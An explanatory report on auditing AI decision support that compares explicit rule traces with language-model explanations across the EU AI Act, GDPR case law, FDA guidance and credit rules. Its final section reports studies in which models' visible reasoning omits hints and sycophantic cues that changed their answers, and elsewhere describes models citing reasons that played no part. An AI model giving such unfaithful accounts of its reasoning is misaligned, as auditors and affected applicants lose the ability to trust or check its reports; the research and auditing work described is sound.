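# Auditing AI Decision Support: What Explicit Evidence Rules Can and Cannot Show

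## What an audit of decision support has to establish

Decision support is software that recommends or prepares a decision for which a person or organisation remains responsible. A lender may use it to screen loan applications, and a hospital may use it to suggest a treatment that a doctor then orders or rejects. Some laws and some organisations' policies require the basis of a recommendation to be open to inspection. The inspector is often an auditor who did not build the software and usually arrives after staff have relied on it for some time.

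The evidence basis of an automated answer is the facts, documents and rules that supposedly support it. A lender can cite a document that played no part in a loan refusal, or one that played a part but does not support the refusal. An auditor needs to be able to detect both problems.

Organisations have two main ways to open the evidence basis to inspection. They can write explicit evidence rules, which are executable statements of which evidence counts, how much is needed, and what conclusion follows. Or they can use generated explanations, in which a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text) states reasons or cites sources for an answer. Many systems combine the two.

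### One loan application, three designs

*Explainability-Driven Quality Assessment for Rule-Based Systems* (Seneviratne, Capuzzo and Van Woensel, 2025) uses three loan applicants to show what a rule can record. Alex has a credit score of 680, monthly debt of $2,000 and a monthly income of $5,000. One rule divides debt by income to get a debt-to-income ratio of 0.40. Another marks anyone with a ratio above 0.349999, in practice 0.35 or more, as "Not Eligible", so Alex fails. Beth has an acceptable ratio of 0.30 but also fails because her credit score of 605 is too low. Charlie, with a ratio of 0.20 and a score of 700, qualifies.

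The software can then print a rule trace, which records the rules that fired (those whose conditions were satisfied) and the facts they used to produce a conclusion. Alex's trace runs backwards from "Not Eligible" to the ratio of 0.40, and from the ratio to the two dollar amounts, with the text of each rule alongside. An auditor can use the trace to redo the division by hand and compare the threshold with the lender's written credit policy. The auditor can also work out that, at Alex's income, this ground for refusal would disappear if monthly debt dropped below $1,750. In this structured-data design, the rules take the figures from database fields, so the trace does not show whether Alex really earns $5,000.

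Now suppose the lender keeps both rules, but a language model fills in the income field by reading a letter from Alex's employer. The income is now a model-read fact, meaning a rule input whose value a language model has judged from free text or other unstructured material. Say the letter gives a salary of $5,000 a month and adds that bonuses usually add about $1,000 a month. If the model enters 5,000, the ratio is 0.40 and the rule fires, but if it enters 6,000, the ratio is 0.33 and the rule does not fire. In this document-reading design, the outcome can depend on how the model interpreted one sentence about bonuses, but the trace records only the number it entered.

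In a generated-answer design, the lender drops the executable rules. It gives a language model Alex's file and the credit policy and asks for a recommendation with reasons. The model might write that Alex's debts are too high for the income and cite the policy's 35 per cent limit. Both statements could be true, but no rule has run, and an auditor cannot tell from these reasons whether the debt-to-income ratio influenced the recommendation or whether the model would have recommended refusing Alex even with half the debt.

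Explicit rules can also restrict what evidence other rules may use. In *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages*, Bouzinier (2026) adds "meta-predicates" to the decision logic for classifying genetic variants. Each one specifies the types of evidence a rule may use, and the system checks this before anyone deploys the rule, whether a person or an AI wrote it. A lender could likewise bar its income rule from accepting a figure that a model read from an unsigned letter. Bouzinier presents this as a complement to methods that explain a result afterwards, which can reveal a bad kind of evidence only after the system has used it.

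### The first rule traces

Rule traces date from the 1970s, when researchers built "expert systems", programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. One of the best known, MYCIN, advised physicians on infectious diseases. Its explanations began as a debugging aid, according to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by members of the project. Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed, in the programming language LISP, the rule that had led the program to ask its current question. The team saw that physicians could use the same display if it were in English. Randall Davis then turned the command into WHY, which a user could repeat to follow the reasoning upward to its top, and added HOW, which let the user follow its branches downward.

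*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program lists three facts it has already established about the organism, then gives the rule it is trying to apply: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae. A few questions later, the physician asks HOW the program established one of the three facts, the result of a gram stain (a laboratory test that sorts bacteria into two groups). The program replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the physician had answered, because the chain of rules ended at something the physician had typed in. Both commands relied on a "history tree", which stored every goal the program had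 pursued, the rules it had tried, and the reason for each failure.

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the field, recounts that physicians ignored advice that came without a rationale, and that listing the program's goals and steps was not an adequate rationale. A trace of these steps shows that a rule fired but gives no reason to believe the rule. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* says that the rule needs support from a "deeper level of knowledge".

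MYCIN's explanations were stiff, but the program built them from the same rules it used to reach its conclusions. A language model writes fluent reasons that fit the case, with no guarantee that those reasons produced the answer. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), which covers sorting alerts about possible money laundering, therefore sets requirements that MYCIN's designers had little reason to consider. Every material claim in the model's rationale must point to a retrievable item of evidence with a stable identifier. The system must also support "what-if" changes to key inputs, to check that the decision and the rationale change together coherently.

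### Interpretability, explanation and auditability

"Interpretable", "explainable" and "auditable" have different meanings, though people often use them interchangeably. *The Need for Standardised Explainability* (Benchekroun, Rahimi and colleagues, 2020) relates interpretability to how a model behaves, auditability to whether it behaves as expected, and explainability to how it takes every decision. The paper's definition of explainability is very broad, covering the model's parts and construction as well as its individual decisions. Narrower definitions are more useful to an auditor. A system is interpretable if a person can follow how it works, an explanation is an account of one answer, and a system is auditable if an outsider can test a claim about it.

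Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), makes a related distinction in its guidance for organisations, *What goes into an explanation?* Outcome-based explanations cover a particular decision, while process-based explanations cover how the organisation governed the system's design and use. The ICO also identifies auditors as a separate audience, who may need a different level of detail from the person affected by the decision.

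A system can have one of these properties and lack the others. A lender that publishes its two rules runs interpretable software, but if it keeps no logs, no outsider can test whether those rules decided Alex's case. A refusal letter explains the decision to Alex but contains very little that an auditor can use. An auditor who is allowed to submit trial applications to a neural network can test the claim that its recommendation stays the same when only the applicant's name changes, even if nobody can follow the network's inner workings.

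Auditability is therefore a property of particular claims more than of whole systems. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) define verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood can be assessed using evidence and arguments. "The software refuses every applicant with a ratio of 0.35 or more, and stores the figures it used" meets this definition, whereas "Our loan software is transparent" hardly does. Brundage and colleagues also observe that outsiders often struggle to judge whether a developer's conduct matches its stated principles, and they treat interpretability, audit trails and third-party auditing as separate remedies.

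### Criterion, evidence and conclusion

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the general auditing guidance from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that many professions share, defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and determining how far the audit criteria are met. The guidelines cover management systems, meaning the policies and processes an organisation uses to reach its objectives. They can be used for other audits if the auditors give special thought to the competence needed, which for decision support would include some ability to read rules and test models.

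An audit criterion is the stated standard against which an auditor judges the evidence. It can come from a law, a contract or the organisation's own policy. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) require auditors to assess whether management's criteria are adequate and, where they are not, to identify better ones with the board or senior management. To judge whether a system's explicit rules are the right ones, an auditor needs a criterion from outside the rule file, such as the credit policy the rules should implement. Comparing the software with its own rule file shows only whether it follows those rules.

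The Institute of Internal Auditors asks auditors to gather information that is relevant to the audit's objectives, reliable (factual and current), and sufficient. Information is more reliable when auditors obtain it themselves or from an independent source, and when other evidence corroborates it. It is sufficient if another informed, competent person could use it to repeat the work and reach the same conclusions. Similarly, *Fieldwork Standards for Performance Audits*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), calls for "sufficient, appropriate evidence" as a reasonable basis for findings and conclusions in audits of government programmes. Alex's trace is clearly relevant, but it comes from the lender's own software and covers only one applicant. To draw conclusions about the lender's decisions in general, an auditor would sample cases and check at least some incomes against payroll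 records.

Auditors compare the evidence with a criterion to reach a finding, and they draw the audit conclusion from the findings together. ISO wants auditors who work independently to "reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances". This is fairly easy with the structured-data design, because a second auditor can run the same rules on the same stored figures. With the other two designs, the second auditor also needs the exact documents, the instructions to the model and the model version, and even then a repeat run may produce a different reading or different reasons. When the evidence no longer exists, the Institute of Internal Auditors requires auditors to decide whether its absence is itself a finding, so the audit report may record that a lender kept no copy of the employer's letter.

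### What each kind of auditor can see

Internal auditors are employees or contractors of the organisation they examine, and in principle they see the most. The Institute of Internal Auditors expects boards and senior managers to give them unrestricted access to data, records, information, personnel and physical property. An internal auditor at the lender could read the rule file, pull the model's logs and ask the credit officer why the limit is 0.35. Their independence is a concern, so the Institute wants the head of internal audit to report directly to the board.

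Outside auditors, who may act for a customer or belong to an independent firm, generally see only what a contract or the organisation's consent allows. They may only be able to submit test cases and read the answers. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) draws on earlier arguments that such black-box interaction can miss information an auditor needs to test a developer's claims. It also warns that having access is different from having usable evidence, and it measures how far audit reports written by language models rely on internal evidence from the wrong case. At the lender, such evidence would be a complete and genuine trace of Beth's application in Alex's folder. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns third-party assessment of the leading AI companies, combines "deep, secure, and timely access" with independent auditors and graded levels of assurance, and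 considers alternatives to having the audited company pay.

ISO groups regulators with independent audit firms as third parties. This makes sense for independence, but the two differ in access. A regulator can often compel an organisation to produce records that a private auditor could only request, though the extent of this power depends on the statute. Even a regulator cannot recover what the organisation never recorded. This limit matters most for the document-reading and generated-answer designs, where more of the decision happens outside any rule.

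### The auditor's questions, in order

Most of the later questions in an audit have no clear answer until the auditor has settled the earlier ones. For instance, an auditor cannot count the mistakes a loan officer missed without first knowing which recommendations were mistakes.

1. What must the lender show? The auditor settles the criteria before looking at any recommendation.
2. What decided the case? The auditor follows Alex's application from arrival to recommendation and marks each step as the work of a rule, a model or a person.
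3. Is the rule sound? The limit of 0.35 may misstate the policy, or the rules may have no provision for an applicant without a recorded income. Abstention, a system's refusal to give a positive answer when required rules or evidence are missing, may be the correct result there.
4. Is the evidence sound? The employer's letter has to be genuine and current. It also has to provide evidential support, which means good reason to believe the claim that the lender draws from it.
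5. Did the stated reasons matter? A faithful explanation names what actually produced the answer, whether or not the answer is right. The auditor can try a counterfactual test: cut Alex's debt to $1,000, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the answer changes.
6. Do reviewers catch errors? A loan officer who signs every recommendation protects applicants only by noticing the bad ones. In a seeded-error test the auditor puts known wrong recommendations before reviewers and counts how many they catch.
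7. Who answers for the result? MYCIN's developers expected physicians to understand its advice well enough to accept responsibility for acting on it. At a lender that buys its model from one company and its rule file from another, the auditor may have to work out who, if anyone, is in that position.

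## Establishing what the law requires to be shown

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions. An auditor cannot test a lender against that phrase alone, and first has to work out who owes the explanation, who receives it, when, and what record would show that the lender had failed to give it. Under Article 86, the lender owes the explanation to the person affected, and it must cover the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's "main elements". A usable audit criterion might require that, for every refused applicant who asks, the lender states where the software's output entered the decision and which facts led to the refusal, and that both statements agree with the case file.

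Article 86 does not explicitly require the statements to agree with the file; that requirement is the auditor's interpretation. Auditors need to mark such additions, because a lender that fails to meet them may or may not have broken the law.

### Which systems the EU AI Act covers, and from when

Most of the Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk, including evaluating a person's creditworthiness and assessing eligibility for public benefits. Under the Act, the company that develops a system is its provider, and the organisation that uses it, such as a lender, is its deployer.

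A lender that runs only the two rules from the loan example may fall outside the Act, because the Act's recitals exclude systems that merely execute rules defined solely by people. But systems that use explicit rules are not always exempt. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the Act, adds a list of system types for the bodies that certify AI systems, and the list gives expert and knowledge-based systems their own code.

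The document-reading design is harder to exempt. The Act lets some Annex III systems avoid the high-risk label if they perform a "narrow procedural task" or a preparatory one, and a provider might argue that a model which only copies an income figure out of a letter qualifies. Draft European Commission guidelines make this argument difficult, according to *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026), a law firm's review of the changes. The guidelines treat several AI systems as one when their joint outputs influence an individual decision, and human involvement does not affect the classification. If the final guidelines keep this approach, the lender probably could not separate the letter-reading model from the recommendation it feeds, and a loan officer's signature would not change the classification. Kowalski expected the final version by the end of 2026.

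The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The amending regulation moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Sources give different adoption dates for the amendment because adoption took several steps. The Council of the European Union (2026) records the European Parliament's position of 16 June and its own decision of 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026, the date to cite, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July.

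It is less clear whether Article 86 already applies. The amendment postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so the general start date of 2 August 2026 still applies to it. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, another law firm's note, also concludes that obligations the amendment does not specifically address keep their dates.

However, the right covers only decisions that rest on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the provision that classifies those systems as high-risk is among the postponed ones. The transitional clause in Article 111(2) also helps the lender, because it applies the regulation to high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.) A lender could therefore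 argue in good faith that nobody can yet invoke Article 86 against software it installed in 2025. The formal start date favours the applicant, but the lender's argument has real merit. An auditor should record which reading the lender has adopted and who approved it.

### What the Act requires for logs, documents and explanations

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The amended text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Because credit systems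 have no such list, a log showing only that Alex's application entered the system at a certain time and came out as "Not Eligible" might arguably be enough, although an auditor would learn far more from a rule trace.

Logs can also be deleted before an audit. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep their logs under financial services law instead. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years. An auditor who examines a year-old decision could therefore find complete documentation of the system but no log of the case.

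A generated explanation cannot replace these logs, because text that a model writes on request is not an automatic record of events. But the logs can make the explanation easier to test if they keep everything a second auditor needs to repeat the run.

Article 11 and Annex IV require the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. This documentation is for public authorities and the bodies that certify AI systems, and must describe the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise, and the relevance of its different parameters. For the structured-data design, a provider could meet much of this with the rule file and a note on why the limit is 0.35. The provider of a generated-answer system can describe its instructions and test results, but will struggle to say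 how much weight the model gives to each part of an applicant's file. A language model could help draft either set of documentation. Because the documentation describes the system in general, even a perfect set would not show why the lender refused Alex.

Under Article 13, a deployer must be able to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider's instructions must state how accurate the system is, what could reduce that accuracy and, where applicable, what the system can do to help explain its output. Article 14 requires the provider to equip human overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated suggestions.

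A provider could offer generated explanations as one tool for interpreting output. Neither article prohibits this, but neither makes an explanation sufficient by itself, which is sensible because people often overlook errors even when software gives reasons. For these two articles, an auditor would want to see what the loan officers can do with the explanation, such as whether they can open the employer's letter from the same screen.

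Article 86 gives the affected person a right to an explanation from the deployer, provided the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not prescribe how to produce the explanation, so the lender could have a language model draft the letter to Alex. The lender would still have to correctly describe the software's role and the main elements of the decision, and it could not establish either by asking the model that wrote the letter.

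### The procedure "actually applied"

Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives some people a right of this kind. It entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that an organisation makes solely by automated processing and that have legal or similarly significant effects. A lender whose officers actually decide each case may fall outside the provision. However, in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's highest court held that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it, so having an officer sign the refusal does not necessarily avoid the duty to provide this information.

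The Court of Justice of the European Union gave the leading judgment on what this information must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but withheld further details on grounds of trade secrecy. The information it supplied, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was contrary to the facts, so the agency had apparently not explained the assessment that led to CK's refusal.

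The Court held that CK could require an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let her understand which of her data the agency used. If the "actual" profiling differed from the result the agency had given her, the agency would have to explain the difference. The agency must explain the processing even if it is complex.

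An expert appointed by the Austrian court had proposed a much longer list. It included the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide the scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the agency's account. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list as the standard. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. A complete rule trace could fail as an explanation to an applicant for the same reason, even though it would be useful to an auditor.

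As an alternative for this kind of profiling, the Court suggested that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. In the structured-data design, the lender can derive from the rule that Alex would no longer fail on debt if monthly payments fell below $1,750. In the generated-answer design, the lender would have to submit altered versions of Alex's file and compare the results. A language model could easily generate a figure for Alex, but the lender would have no good reason to believe it unless someone had tested the altered files.

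Trade secrets do not justify a blanket refusal. An organisation that considers the information protected must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow this. A lender would do well to keep both a short account for the applicant and a fuller record that an authority could use to check it.

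A generated explanation could easily meet the Court's requirement of plain language. The words "actually applied" are harder to satisfy because they require a faithful explanation. An auditor can turn them into a criterion by asking the lender for evidence, separate from the explanation, that the stated procedure is the one that ran. The wording of the GDPR may also change, since Kowalski reports that a separate proposal to amend it was still before the European Parliament in August 2026. The auditor should use the version in force when the lender made the decision.

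### When a clinician can review the basis

American law uses openness as one test of whether medical software needs regulation. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes decision support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals. It must work with medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines, and it must support recommendations to a health professional. Fourth, the professional must be able to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when they diagnose or treat a patient. Software that fails this criterion is still lawful, but it remains a device and may need clearance or approval before sale.

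*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued on 6 January. For the fourth criterion, the guidance recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended user and patients, and the medical information the software needs. It also recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The output should give relevant facts about the individual patient and flag missing or unexpected data. These recommendations apply however complex or proprietary the software is, though developers may use other approaches that also enable independent review.

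Two similar FDA examples show what does and does not meet the fourth criterion. In one, software searches a database of clinical studies and ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient. In the other, software does much the same for depression treatments. The chemotherapy software meets the criterion because it identifies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study, explains the basis of the ranking, and shows which studies most closely match the patient. The depression software tells clinicians which patient information it uses, but it fails because it does not provide the full reports or identify the closest-matching studies.

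Another failing example is software that recommends follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and clinicians have enough time to consider the advice. Despite the large training set, the software fails because clinicians cannot tell what it took from the patient's record or the radiologist's report, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

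Explicit rules can fit the fourth criterion well. One example that meets it is software that applies practice guidelines to list treatment options for end-stage kidney disease. The software shows how the patient's information matches the guidelines' criteria and whether any expected information was missing from the record. A hospital could produce most of that from a rule trace and the guidelines.

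The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, even if it is well documented, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. Software that detects sepsis or a stroke and raises an alarm therefore remains a device. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, which can lead clinicians to follow bad advice or to miss a problem because no alert appeared. An auditor should therefore check how much time clinicians have to review the software's advice. If a product's labelling assumes an unhurried review but a ward uses the product in emergencies, the labelling is poor evidence that clinicians there can review the basis.

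None of the FDA's examples for this criterion involves reasons written by a language model. Such a model could describe the patient's circumstances and cite relevant studies, which would cover part of what the FDA recommends. But the criterion concerns the basis for the recommendation, and a model can cite a study that had no influence on its output. The developer would need to show that the software had relied on the cited studies. The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether their design meets the criterion. That testing could show whether clinicians understand the reasons on the screen, but not whether the output was actually based on them.

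### Credit refusals, bank models and medicines manufacturing

If Alex's lender is in the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles Alex to reasons for a refusal. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally requires the lender to notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. A lender that refuses credit must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. The lender cannot simply cite internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

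The regulation's sample form includes the reason "excessive obligations in relation to income", which fits Alex's rule trace closely. Beth's trace, however, ends at a credit score of 605 and doesn't include what lowered it. Another statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the score and the key factors that hurt it, so the lender would have to get those factors from the company that supplied the score.

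A language model could write an acceptable notice in either case if it received the reasons from the rules. In the generated-answer design, it could also pick a plausible reason from the sample form, and an auditor who reads only the notices could not tell the difference.

Canada's Guideline E-23 covers how banks, insurers and other federally regulated financial institutions manage model risk. Their supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), published the final version in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. OSFI expects institutions to keep an inventory of their models, including AI models, rate each one's risk, and match the depth of documentation, validation and monitoring to that rating. The audience is the institution's own reviewers and OSFI, and the guideline gives a refused borrower no right to an explanation. A generated explanation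 could be part of a model's documentation, but it could not replace validation by people independent of the model's developers.

European medicines regulators have proposed a much stricter approach to AI in manufacturing. Draft Annex 22 to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, which the European Commission opened for consultation in July 2025, would limit critical uses to static, deterministic models. A static model does not keep learning during use, and a deterministic one always gives the same output for the same input. Critical uses are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The draft would exclude generative AI and large language models from these uses but allow them in less critical work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking the output.

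The draft also calls for manufacturers to record, during testing, which features of the data contributed to a model's decision, such as rejecting a product, and to review whether those features were appropriate. A generated explanation would not meet this standard, because the draft calls for a measurement of what influenced the model. A consultation draft is not binding, so until a final text takes effect, an auditor can use it as a criterion only if the manufacturer has adopted it as policy.

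### The criteria, and the missing test

The table puts these texts into a form an auditor could use to plan the work. Its last column assumes that a language model writes the explanation and that someone at the organisation checks it before use.

| Source | Who must be able to see what | When | Could a generated explanation satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Providers and deployers, and authorities on request: automatic logs of relevant events | During use, for Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 | No, though the logs can include it |
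| EU AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Authorities and certification bodies: the system's logic, design choices and their rationale | Before the system goes on the market, from the same date | No, though a model could help draft the documents |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Deployers and human overseers: enough to interpret, question and override the output | On supply and during use, from the same date | In part, as one aid to interpretation |
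| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The affected person: the system's role and the main elements of the decision | After a decision; formally since 2 August 2026, but disputable until December 2027 | Yes, if it is true |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The person subject to an automated decision: the procedure and principles actually applied | On request, now | Yes, if separate evidence shows that it describes what happened |
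| US device law, section 520(o)(1)(E), fourth criterion | Health professionals: the basis for each recommendation | Before they act on it, with time to review, now | In part, if it identifies the evidence the software relied on |
| US Regulation B | The refused applicant: the specific principal reasons | With the refusal notice or on request, now | Yes, if it gives the factors actually considered |
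| Canada, Guideline E-23 | The institution's reviewers and supervisor: model documentation, validation and monitoring | Throughout the model's life, from 1 May 2027 | Only as part of the documentation |
| EU draft Annex 22 | Manufacturers and inspectors: the features behind a critical model's decisions | During testing, once a final text applies | No |

Several of these entries depend on whether the explanation is true, but most of the texts give no method for checking. The GDPR judgment and the commentary on Regulation B both use the word "actually", so a false account of the decision does not meet either standard, but neither text prescribes a test. The EU AI Act requires providers to declare how accurate a high-risk system is, but it sets no equivalent measure for explanations. Draft Annex 22 comes closest to providing a method because it calls for records of influential features, but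 it would exclude language models from the uses where those records matter most.

CK was lucky that the explanation she received looked suspicious. It suggested that her credit was good, but the operator had refused her for bad credit. If the agency had sent her plausible but invented reasons for a low score, she would have had little cause to doubt them. Language models are good at producing reasons that fit a known outcome, so auditors should expect their unfaithful explanations to be harder to spot than the one CK received.

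One argument for leaving the audit method open is that a test written into statute could suit one kind of system and be useless for the next. Rerunning a case on the same facts is a good check on explicit rules, but it would reveal little about a language model. An auditor might have to check the model's explanation against many altered versions of the case. The AI Act accordingly requires an "appropriate type and degree of transparency", and the FDA accepts alternative approaches. If the documentation for a high-risk system does not show whether an infringement occurred, Article 77 of the Act allows a public body that protects fundamental rights to ask the authority supervising the AI market to organise technical tests of the system.

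This is a good argument against prescribing one test for every system, but it does not justify letting an organisation have no test. A regulator could require each organisation to choose a method, justify the choice and keep the results. Even without such a rule, if the lender's management agrees, the audit criteria can require the lender to have tested its stated reasons on a sample of past cases, using a method suited to the system, and to have recorded how often those reasons failed.

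## How explaining a rule differs from explaining a generated text

A rule trace and a paragraph of generated reasons can give the same grounds for refusing Alex credit: monthly debts are 40 per cent of income, and the credit policy's limit is 35 per cent. The trace records how the software reached the refusal, whereas the paragraph is more text from the model that recommended it and may or may not describe how the model reached that recommendation.

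### What the answer depends on

A rule *R* takes facts *x* and gives a conclusion *y*, so *y* = *R*(*x*). In Alex's case, *x* is the debt and income, *R* is the 35 per cent limit and *y* is the refusal. The trace stores all three, so an auditor can recompute the result from the trace alone.

The auditor can also apply *R* to people the software has never processed. Suppose Dana owes $3,200 a month and earns $8,000. Her ratio is also 0.40, so she will also be refused under the rule, whatever her name, employer or address. Because the rule is a simple inequality, the auditor can solve it for debt or income. With the same debt of $2,000 a month, Alex would need to earn more than about $5,714 a month to avoid refusal on this ground.

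A language model, by contrast, generates text piece by piece, and the probability of each piece depends on all the text before it. The model's input, *x*, includes Alex's whole file and the credit policy. If the answer comes first, the model draws an answer *a* from P(*a* | *x*), the probabilities of the possible answers given the input. It then draws an explanation *e* from P(*e* | *x*, *a*), the probabilities of possible explanations given the input and the answer. The answer cannot depend on the explanation, because the explanation had not been written yet. The explanation could still be faithful if the same internal computation produced both, but this procedure does not guarantee it.

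Suppose Alex's file also shows a six-month employment gap. One model refuses applicants with high debt ratios and another refuses applicants with employment gaps, so both refuse Alex. Either could generate the explanation that Alex's debts exceed 35 per cent of income, because that statement is true and fits the policy. If Dana has no employment gap, the first model refuses her and the second approves her. An auditor who has only the explanation of Alex's refusal cannot tell which model the lender uses, so the auditor cannot predict Dana's result or tell Alex what to change.

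Nobody could recompute the refusal from the explanation alone. Even a rerun that reproduced the model's text exactly would use the entire file and the entire model.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that any separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. Even a close match can mislead, as in Rudin's example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simpler model to the scores, found that it depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, since age and criminal history correlate with race and could produce the same pattern. Rudin recommends using models that people can follow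 directly. That advice suits a lender's data on debt and income better than letters from applicants' employers, because Rudin's evidence that simple models lose little accuracy comes mostly from structured data.

A causal explanation identifies what produced an answer, whereas a justification gives good reasons to accept it. An explanation is faithful if it correctly identifies what produced the answer, even if that was a mistake such as a misread date. It is unfaithful if it cites a reason that played no part, however good that reason is. Wenshuo Wang (2026) draws a similar distinction in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, which concerns language models that account for people's choices. Predicting a choice, writing a plausible rationale for it and explaining it require different evidence, and a model can do the first two without doing the third.

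### Four kinds of generated explanation

Reasons written after an answer can provide a defence of it, which an auditor can check against the file and the policy. But the written reasons cannot have produced the answer, because the answer came first.

A model writes its visible reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before its answer. It draws the reasoning *r* from P(*r* | *x*) and then the answer *a* from P(*a* | *x*, *r*), so the answer can depend on the reasoning. But the model still has the whole file *x* and may give the same answer whatever the reasoning contains. If the reasoning is faithful, an auditor could find the step where a decision went wrong.

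Citations link a claim to a document. A faithful citation would show where the model got the claim, for instance that it took Alex's income figure from the employer's letter and not from an old application form.

A model can also report which factors mattered, by scoring each item in the file or stating what change would have altered the answer. Alex could learn from such a report what to do next. It is also the easiest of the four to test, because it predicts how changing the input will affect the answer.

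### Influences missing from visible reasoning

Researchers usually test visible reasoning by planting an influence and looking for it in the text. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models examples in which the position of the correct option followed a pattern, or attributed a suggested answer to an expert. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that these cues shifted the models' answers, but the reasoning never mentioned them. The models Turpin and colleagues tested are now old, and their study matters mostly because later researchers adopted its method.

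In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied the method to newer "reasoning models", which developers train to write out long working before they answer. The researchers added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases in which the hint influenced the answer. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning disclosed the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that disclosed it, so auditors should not take length as a sign of completeness.

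Young repeated the design with 498 questions and 12 models whose weights are publicly available. Hints influenced the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29 per cent of the runs that contained one. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Sycophancy, where the model follows an answer that the user appears to favour, was one of the least disclosed influences, mentioned in the reasoning 53.9 per cent of the time. At a lender, a comparable cue might be a note in Alex's file that a senior officer favours refusal.

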